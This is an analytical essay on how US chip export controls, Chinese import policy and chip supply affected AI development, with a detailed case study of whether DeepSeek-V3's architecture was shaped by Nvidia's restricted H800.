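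Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 100% for a perfect match. For most of a model's parameters, which start out scattered around zero, two unrelated lists score close to 0%. Layer normalisation parameters are different. They rescale the vectors inside the network, and developers usually start all of them at 1. If the numbers in two unrelated lists both have an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the expected similarity is about

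m² ÷ (m² + s²)

With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, this comes to 97%. Two models with no common history could therefore easily reach Ko's figure. A high similarity between attention matrices would have been much stronger evidence.

Upstage denied the allegation and held a public verification session the next day. In response to another complaint, about code, the company said it had used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face, a US company that hosts models, to make Solar Open easier to run, according to Digital Today. The Apache 2.0 licence permits this, and Upstage corrected its wording to cite the licence properly. As with Pangu, shared code is not evidence of shared parameters.

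The plagiarism dispute over Upstage's model ended within days, with a public apology and technical verification, according to Yoo's *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (2026). KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry still planned to check the model again before its evaluation in mid-January. A senior official in the presidential office spoke of a "clean resolution", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. On the public evidence, Upstage's model should count as Korean, even if its engineers learned from Chinese papers.

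South Korea had a second dispute in early 2026, after Naver, the country's largest internet company, used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer can take one component from a Chinese model and still train the rest itself. That would break a strict rule against outside parameters, but it would not make the whole design Chinese. For a study of design, it makes sense to credit the component to Alibaba and judge the other parts separately.

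### Accusations of distillation

In January 2025 the US company OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 another US company, Anthropic, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing the same with its Claude models on a large scale, through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

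DeepSeek's researchers responded to the first accusation in September 2025, when Nature published their paper on R1, a model trained to reason step by step. They said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, a denial that does not cover later models. They also acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text by OpenAI's models. R1 could therefore have picked up some of OpenAI's work without deliberate copying, and similarities between the models' answers would not show whether copying was deliberate. Account records are better evidence of intent, but the accusers hold them and outsiders cannot easily check them.

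Even if the accusations are true, they have little bearing on who designed the architecture. A model can learn from another model's answers how to solve a problem or write a program, but not how many layers the other model has or how it stores earlier text. In the *TextSeal* experiment, the student remained a Qwen model after learning from its teacher. DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI's answers and still have invented multi-head latent attention.

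Distillation complicates claims about performance and cost. If a Chinese model scores well partly because it was trained on an American model's outputs, its score overstates what the Chinese developer achieved alone, and its training budget leaves out the cost of building the American model. A developer with few chips also has more reason to distil, because buying another model's answers can replace some of the computation that reinforcement learning would need. A chip shortage could therefore change how a company trains its models without changing their structure.

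## Which chips each country can get

Besides legal permission to buy chips, a developer needs a suitable kind of chip, enough of them, software that makes them usable, and some confidence of getting more later. A country can have some of these without the others. In early 2025, Chinese companies could order hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H20 chips and run their existing programs on them, but the H20 was slow at arithmetic, and that April the US government in effect halted those sales. The US government cannot stop Huawei from selling its Ascend chips inside China, but Huawei has struggled to make enough of them, and developers have to adapt their software before using them.

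Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A developer who moves to another maker's chips has to rewrite or replace the routines that calculate attention, send tokens to experts and move data between chips. That work is worthwhile only if the developer can still buy the same kind of chip for its next model, so doubts about future supply can discourage it from using a chip that is available today.

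### From the A100 to the H20

The first US controls aimed at AI chips came in autumn 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes how they became public in two stages, a partial disclosure on 1 September and the full policy on 7 October. They blocked Nvidia and its US rival AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. The thresholds are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. It gave each chip a score for arithmetic:

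score = trillion operations per second × bits per operation

Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The Bureau would normally refuse the licence. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has links of exactly 600 GB per second, so it narrowly met both conditions. The H100 scores about 15,800.

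The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one specification. It reduced interconnect bandwidth to 400 GB per second and kept computing speed the same, which turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the Bureau overestimated interconnect as a bottleneck and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

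A year later the Bureau largely agreed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the interconnect condition, so any chip with a score of 4,800 now needed a licence, however slow its links. The new rule also covered weaker chips if they packed a lot of arithmetic into a small area. Otherwise, a buyer could simply have combined many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. The measure is called performance density:

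performance density = score ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

A data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Chips below that density fell into a second tier if they had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could avoid needing a licence for second-tier chips by notifying the Bureau in advance.

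Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368. If it has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9. Both figures are just low enough to keep the H20 out of even the second tier, and Nvidia probably designed it that way.

### Why the H800 and the H20 are so different

The table gives commonly reported specifications for the Nvidia chips in this history and for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. The figures are peak values, which real programs do not reach. The last row gives the score that US rules use.

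| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in BF16, trillion operations per second | 989 | 989 | 148 | 989 | about 780 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Interconnect to nearby chips | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.78 TB/s |
| Score | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 | 15,800 | about 12,500 |

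The H800 performs like the H100 on work that stays within one chip. The H20 has the same chip-to-chip links as the H100 and faster memory, because the 2023 rule limited neither, but it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput.

This matters most in pretraining. At 40% of their peak speed, 16,000 H100s could train Meta's largest Llama 3 model in about 70 days. The same number of H20s would take about 15 months. With H800s, the training time depends on how much data the chips have to exchange, which the developer can influence by changing the model's structure or how the work is divided among the chips. Slow arithmetic is harder to design around, so the developer has to buy more chips, train for longer or choose a training run with fewer operations. An interconnect limit therefore gives a company more reason to change how its model is built, while an arithmetic limit mostly affects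 how much training the company can do.

The H20 is better than the H100 at generating text. IFP, a US think tank that campaigned against the H20's sale, says it is 20% faster at inference. Its memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly the same percentage, as expected when memory reads limit speed. The 2023 rule predates the reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning that made inference so important to development. IFP argued that by early 2025, a control that didn't cover memory left out much of what frontier developers needed.

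The difference also makes it hard to express a country's chip supply as one number. IFP estimated that China had roughly a million H20s in early 2025. These equal about 150,000 H100s in arithmetic performance and about 1.2 million H100s in memory bandwidth.

### Three changes of policy in ten months

By spring 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some 1.3 million more H20s for over $16 billion, according to IFP. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell them. According to an Nvidia filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This restored interconnect bandwidth as a criterion and added memory bandwidth for the first time.

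The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer, which already required a licence under the 2022 rule. IFP had calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would count as one. To stay below that, the three companies would have had to spread their new chips over about 500 data centres. IFP thought Tencent had probably already exceeded the limit.

Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed. It also sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, perhaps 370,000 chips at the average price of the Chinese orders. Fortune (2025) reported that in July the US government signalled it might allow sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China.

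The United States made a much larger concession in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies easily. It can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, and it has more and faster memory. Nvidia's newest chip, the Rubin, scores at least 140,000, far above the limit.

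The concession limited how many chips could be sold as well as which kind. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to US customers. The exporter had to certify that no American order would be delayed, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they left. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), sending them through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff.

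### What China has let in

Few H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). US reluctance does not explain this well. The number of licensed buyers was growing (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026), and Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

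The Chinese government was itself restricting purchases. It requires import licences, which it grants case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s to arrive under these licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US had apparently licensed each company to buy up to 100,000, but the Chinese authorities required most of these chips to stay outside the mainland.

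It is unclear where the chips were supposed to go. The January rule allowed case-by-case review only for users in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. Few places could have satisfied both governments, but Hong Kong may have, because US export rules treat it as part of China.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If he is right, the government has chosen part of the shortage that Chinese developers face. A Chinese company that trains on Ascend chips in 2026 may be responding to its own government's industrial policy as much as to US controls.

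On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. The US still permitted the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with President Trump, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), so the halt may not last. At the start of December, a Chinese developer could not count on getting H200s even with licences from both governments.

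### Chips made in China

Chinese makers now supply over half of China's AI chip market, while Nvidia still leads in training frontier models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). The main Chinese suppliers are Huawei, Alibaba's chip company T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon. Market share is a poor measure of computing power, because Chinese makers could have reached 50% partly through a drop in Nvidia's sales, and because a chip used for serving a finished model counts the same as one used for pretraining.

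Huawei's output in 2025 depended heavily on parts from abroad. According to IFP, it had obtained more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of US controls. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so that was enough for about a million chips. Huawei had also stockpiled more than a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, before the US restricted its export in December 2024. IFP said that Chinese companies could not yet make either component at scale, and estimated that the 910C ran at about 60% of the H100's speed at inference.

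A million such chips would equal about 600,000 H100s at inference, which is substantial, but it was unclear what would happen when the stock ran out. China can make fairly advanced chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although US controls were meant to hold the country at 14 or 16 nanometres, as CSIS recounts in *Where the Chips Fall*. But making phone processors does not show that China can make large AI chips by the million, and those chips also need the memory.

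Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would start using memory of its own design in 2026, beginning with the Ascend 950PR. It listed that chip's memory bandwidth as 1.6 TB per second, half that of the 910C. The 950PR supports FP8, which could make up for the lower bandwidth, but for developers who stay with BF16, it would be worse than the 910C at generating text.

The US has also tried to stop Chinese designers from having their chips made abroad. Its rules presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. In November 2026 the Bureau narrowed the ways manufacturers can overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce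 access in the short term and give the Chinese government more reason to speed up domestic production.

### Renting computing power abroad

A company can train models on rented chips. For nearly twenty years, the Bureau of Industry and Security held that providing cloud computing is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. From November 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its sites in other countries, a requirement the Bureau restated in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But it could rent the same chips from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

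The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Bureau regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The administration then acted under its existing powers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 still treats the chip as the export, but whether a licence is needed now depends on who will use the chip. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

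About 760 H100s, or at most 86 Rubins, have a combined score of twelve million. Running at 40% of peak speed for 60 days, 760 H100s would perform about 4% of the operations Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and small models without the data centre needing a licence, but not enough for a frontier pretraining run.

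The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. That would be several times the value of the H20 orders of 2025, which suggests that rented computing had become a larger source of advanced chips for Chinese developers than legal imports. However, the figure is a forecast of lost sales, and data centres that serve Chinese companies also have other customers.

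It is less clear how many chips reached Chinese developers illegally. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the US bans from export to China, but does not say what those signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told the site that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The November rule makes claims about whether renting chips there was legal at the time, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

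Members of Congress are asking for records of a Singapore investigation into whether a company called Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

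None of this gives a reliable number, but it means that the chips a Chinese company could legally import may not be the ones it trained on. A developer that rented Blackwell systems abroad had good chips and Nvidia's software, but it couldn't be sure of keeping access, because the US could block such rentals at short notice and has now largely done so.

### Other countries

The 2023 rule extended the US licence requirement beyond China to several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers there, unlike those in China, could expect approval unless they or their parent company were headquartered in China. Japan, South Korea, India and nearly all of Europe are exempt, so a company there can import even a Rubin without a licence, as long as it is not Chinese-owned and does not rent too much of its capacity to Chinese customers.

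The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted all countries into tiers. Japan, South Korea and some European countries were in the top tier. India, the Gulf states and several members of the European Union would have faced caps on how many chips they could import. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. Developers in India therefore kept their access, but for four months they had reason to expect a cap.

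The November rule also requires licences for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips would go on to China. It exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

Developers in countries with no legal limits are still limited by supply and money. IFP cites Huang as saying that manufacturing capacity limits Nvidia's sales, and notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Kress said in November 2026 that the backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the loss of the Chinese market. Japanese and Indian developers can legally buy the best chips but have to compete for them with companies that order far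 more. Mistral's Large 4 shows that a European company can get enough chips for a frontier-sized model, though Mistral used only about a quarter as many as Meta had for Llama 3 two years earlier.

Epoch AI compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters from public reports and added up their arithmetic speeds. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan had only small shares, despite their long-established supercomputing programmes. These shares are rough because the dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and they could be well off if companies in some countries disclose less than those in others, as Chinese companies may.

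Epoch assigned each cluster to the country where it is located. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents do not count towards China's share, and an American company's data centre in Japan counts as Japanese. Epoch also added up the chips' arithmetic speeds, so an H20 counts for only 15% as much as an H100, although the H20 generates text faster. China's 15% share is therefore a better guide to how much pretraining its data centres can do than to how many users they can serve or how much reinforcement learning they can do.

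## DeepSeek-V3 and the slowed-down Nvidia H800

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou funded by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, the export version of Nvidia's H100. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

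V3 is the best documented case of a model designed around a restricted chip, because its engineers published the details of their hardware and the reasons for many of their choices. The following year, Zhao and colleagues wrote a paper on this subject for a computer architecture conference, so it may give the hardware more weight than the engineers did at the time.

An H800 server holds eight chips. Nvidia cut the speed of the links between them from 900 GB per second to 400. Both figures combine the two directions, so a chip can send at most 200 GB per second. DeepSeek achieved about 160. Each chip also has its own network connection for reaching chips in other servers, which carries 50 GB per second in each direction. The export rules did not slow this network, and Meta's H100 clusters for Llama 3 had connections of the same nominal speed.

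Regulation also affected how many chips DeepSeek used. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over two thousand. That gave DeepSeek a reason to reduce computation, and V3 needs about 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. A small number of chips does not favour any particular model structure, but a slow link between chips might, because it makes some ways of arranging a model much slower to train than others.

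### At most four servers per token

Most of V3's layers have one shared expert that processes every token and 256 other experts, from which the router picks eight for each token. During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each server held 32 experts, with four on each chip.

The router may send a token to experts on at most four of the eight servers, a rule that DeepSeek calls node-limited routing ("node" means server). It works as follows:

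1. The router gives each of the 256 experts a score for how well it suits the token.
2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores.
3. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals.
4. From the 128 experts on those servers, it picks the eight with the highest scores.

A chip needs some time *t* to send one token's vector to another server. If the token's eight experts are on eight different servers, sending the vector to all of them takes 8*t*. If several experts are on the same server, the chip can send a single copy there, and the receiving chip can pass it on over the faster links inside the server. Sending then takes *Mt*, where *M* is the number of servers. The router never picks experts on more than four servers, so sending takes at most 4*t*.

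Two separate measures save time here. The first, passing copies on inside a server, is done in software and would work with any router. If a token's eight experts were scattered at random, they would be on about 5.3 servers on average, so this measure alone would reduce the average from 8*t* to about 5.3*t*. The second, limiting each token to four servers, is part of the model's design because it changes which experts a token can use. It cuts average traffic by roughly another quarter and halves the worst case.

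The arrangement depends on the links inside a server being faster than the network between servers. The links carry 160 GB per second and the network carries 50, so a server can pass a token to 3.2 experts in the time it takes to receive one copy. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 could therefore have used up to 13 experts per token on four servers without increasing communication time.

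Zhao and colleagues present node-limited routing as a response to the H800, but the export rules explain little of it. The limit reduces traffic on the network between servers, which the rules did not restrict. Passing tokens on within a server adds traffic to its internal links, which Nvidia slowed. On an H100, those links would be nominally nine times as fast as the network instead of four times, so passing tokens on would take even less time. With unrestricted chips and the same network, DeepSeek would have had at least as much reason to adopt the limit.

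### Dividing the training among the chips

The slower links matter most for tensor parallelism, because it requires the chips to swap partial results in every layer. Developers usually keep these swaps inside one server, where the links are fastest. At nominal speeds, a swap takes 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the limited bandwidth inside the server.

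The original report emphasizes memory instead. The engineers write that they saved enough of it to train without tensor parallelism, which they call "costly". For example, they saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, and by keeping a running average of the parameters in CPU memory. These explanations are compatible, since the memory savings made it possible to avoid tensor parallelism and the slow links made avoiding it more worthwhile.

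Meta used tensor parallelism for Llama 3, splitting its matrices among eight full-speed H100s. We would expect this if the H800's slow links led DeepSeek to avoid tensor parallelism. However, Llama 3 is a dense model and has no experts to spread over the chips instead, so Meta might have made the same choice with H800s.

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over eight servers. Exchanging data with the experts took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

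The engineers solved this with a schedule called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe splits both into smaller steps: attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' calculations, and returning the results. It then pairs a forward pass for one batch of text with a backward pass for another, so the chip can calculate for one batch while data for the other is in transit. Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, which requires each chip to hold parameters for two stages instead of one.

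Moving the data also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processor units, or 15%, to sending, forwarding and combining data. Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers to add a separate processor for this work. An H100 would probably have the same problem, because with the same division of work it would also need to forward data between the network and the links inside the server.

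With these measures, the H800s ran at 39 to 44% of their peak BF16 speed, depending on how the operations in attention are counted. These percentages somewhat overstate the chips' efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, for which the peak speed is twice as high.

### A smaller cache

In standard attention, every head has its own key and value for each token. V3 has 128 heads, and each key and each value has 128 numbers, so a standard cache would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores 576.

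It does this by multiplying the token's vector of 7,168 numbers by a learned matrix that reduces it to 512. The cache stores this short vector, and other learned matrices can reconstruct the keys and values of all 128 heads from it. A further 64 numbers, which all heads share, record the token's position in the text. At two bytes per number, the size of the cache is

576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

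Zhao and colleagues compare this figure, about 70 KB, with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's heads share keys and values, so it stores 2,048 numbers per layer, but it has 126 layers. Its cache is about seven times as large as DeepSeek-V3's because it stores 3.6 times as many numbers per layer and has twice as many layers. Only the difference in numbers per layer comes from the attention method.

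MLA shrinks the key-value cache, which reduces the memory capacity and bandwidth needed. The H800 has as much of both as the H100, so its slower links do not explain why DeepSeek wanted a smaller cache. A smaller cache lets each chip serve more users, which would benefit a company with few chips of any kind, but also one with many chips that wanted to lower its prices.

### Training in FP8

Using FP8 instead of BF16 doubles the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication on the H800, but it reduces precision. Eight bits allow only 256 different values, so the software has to scale the numbers in a matrix to fit the format's range. A single very large number can then push the rest so close to zero that they lose most of their precision.

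DeepSeek therefore scaled small groups of numbers separately. It used groups of 128 for the vectors passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters, so an extreme value affects only the scaling of its own group or block. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in formats with more bits.

The H800 caused another problem because it keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the thousands of products in an FP8 matrix multiplication. When DeepSeek tested this on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. Its engineers solved the problem by moving the running total to other circuits on the chip after every 128 products and adding it up there with 32 bits. They tested the whole method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25%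 of the loss in BF16 training.

The chip clearly shaped the method here, since the engineers describe moving the totals as a compromise forced by a hardware deficiency. But they attribute the deficiency to Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so an American company training in FP8 on unrestricted chips would have had to deal with it too.

### What limits the speed of the finished model

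Zhao and colleagues' ceilings on V3's speed, about 67 and 1,200 tokens per second, come from a short calculation. They assume that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, the eight that the router picks and the shared one. Its vector contains about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way to the expert and two bytes each on the way back. For each layer, the exchange takes

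(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB per second = 120.96 microseconds

To stay busy, the chips alternate between two batches, calculating for one while exchanging data for the other. In the best case, the calculations fit within the time the exchanges take. Each layer then takes as long as two exchanges, or 241.92 microseconds, and all 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds. This gives a maximum of about 67 tokens per second for each user.

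The higher ceiling is for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that connects 72 newer chips at 900 GB per second in each direction. On that system, the exchange would take 6.72 microseconds and generating a whole token would take 0.82 milliseconds.

The H800's slower links do not explain this eighteenfold difference. The 50 GB per second in the calculation is the speed of the network between servers, and H100s on the same network would have had the same limit of 67 tokens per second. The H100's links are also advertised at 900 GB per second, but that figure counts both directions, and the links connect only the eight chips in a server, far too few to hold 256 experts with one on each. Export controls matter here because they keep the GB200 out of China.

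DeepSeek used fewer chips than the calculation assumes. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the company generated text on groups of 144 H800s, each holding two of the selectable experts and a copy of the shared one.

V3 can recover some speed by predicting more than one token at a time. A small extra module guesses the token after next, and the model then checks the guess. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of these guesses are right, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. In the original report, the engineers say that they added the module mainly to improve training and that it could "also" speed up generation. Zhao and colleagues' later paper focuses on hardware and emphasizes speed much more, so someone who read only that paper could easily conclude that DeepSeek added the module because its hardware was slow.

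### What came from DeepSeek-V2

MLA, the design of the experts and an early form of the routing limit all came from DeepSeek-V2, a 236-billion-parameter model that the company released in May 2024. According to *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025), MLA reduced the memory needed for the cache, and the mixture of experts reduced the arithmetic. The paper also says that, to limit traffic between chips, V2 restricted each token to experts on a few of them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for this restriction, and adds that V2 already overlapped some of the traffic with the shared expert's calculations.

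These features predate V3 but not necessarily the H800, which was more than a year old when V2 came out. Mohanty writes that DeepSeek took the chip's slow links into account in V2's training. Still, the purposes given for MLA and for the experts have nothing to do with links inside a server.

In a July 2024 interview (available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described how MLA began. A young researcher reviewed how attention methods had developed and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Liang also said that the company studied new structures to get stronger models out of "limited resources", and that its problem had been the bans on advanced chips, never money. The idea may have come from curiosity, and the shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek willing to spend months on it. But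 Liang did not say this about MLA specifically, and any company would have found V2's low running costs useful. DeepSeek priced V2 at about a seventh of what Llama 3 70B cost to use and still made a small profit.

### Which features the H800 explains

The table gives the results of the four tests for V3's main features. The third column shows whether each feature relieves the shortage that set the H800 apart from the H100.

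| Feature | DeepSeek's stated reason | Relieves the slower links inside a server? | What other builders did, or DeepSeek did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Slow links inside servers | Yes | Meta used it for Llama 3 on H100s |
| At most four servers per token | Slow network between servers | No, adds traffic to them | Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 dropped the limit |
| Overlapping calculation and data exchange | Exchange took as long as calculation | Partly | DeepSeek-V4 has a finer-grained version |
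| MLA | Smaller cache | No | Kimi K2 and GLM-5 kept it, DeepSeek-V4 replaced it |
| Mixture of experts | Cheaper training | No | Google used it years earlier, Meta adopted it in 2025 |
| FP8 training | Faster arithmetic, less memory and traffic | Partly | DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts in FP4 |

Avoiding tensor parallelism is the only choice in the table that clearly follows from Nvidia's cut. That choice affected how DeepSeek organised training, but not the model's structure. When DeepSeek ran V3 for users, it did use tensor parallelism across groups of four chips.

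Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a close comparison because its design is so similar to V3's. Shaowei Liu, an engineer at Moonshot, writes that the company tested many other structures before training K2 and that none did better than V3's. Moonshot therefore kept MLA and the mixture of experts, but let tokens go to experts on any server. In Liu's view, grouping experts helps mainly when each chip holds several of them and the work needs balancing, whereas a freer choice of experts makes the model better. Liu assumes that the chips can exchange all their data while they calculate, without delay, so the analysis does not address the traffic that led DeepSeek to impose the limit. Liu does not say which chips Moonshot used, but if they were H800s, the chip did not make the limit necessary.

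Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. Liu says that DeepSeek had chosen a high number to make the most of its chips' bandwidth, at the expense of speed, and that reducing it barely affected K2's quality. Liu's account supports the GLM-5 developers' claim that DeepSeek chose the number to suit the H800. But the number suits the H800 because of the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, and the H100 has the same ratio. The number of heads is therefore good evidence that a chip influenced the model, but not that the export rules did.

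DeepSeek removed the limit on servers in V4. It writes in the V4 technical report that it redesigned how it divided work among chips to keep training efficient without the limit. It splits each layer's experts into small batches, so a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for others. The larger version of V4 also has wider experts, with 3,072 hidden units instead of 2,048. The arithmetic per byte sent rises in proportion to that width, which makes it easier to keep the chip busy while the data moves. DeepSeek may also have had faster links, but with these changes it could have dropped the limit without them.

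MLA has spread to models whose developers rejected other parts of V3's design. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a much larger Moonshot model, released in July 2026, that has 24 MLA layers alongside 69 layers with a less resource-intensive type of attention. DeepSeek replaced MLA in V4 with methods that shrink the cache further. These developers wanted a small cache whatever chips they had, as we would expect if DeepSeek adopted MLA because memory is a constraint on any chip.

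### Doubts about which chips DeepSeek used

All of this assumes that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which no outsider has confirmed. The best-known doubt is about how many chips DeepSeek had. ChinaTalk quotes the analyst Dylan Patel's best guess that it had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips, a category that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. That is consistent with the figure of 2,048, which covers only the training of V3 and not the research before it. But if Patel is right, DeepSeek had enough chips for many large experiments, even if it could not connect them all in one cluster, and a general shortage of chips is a weaker explanation for V3's design.

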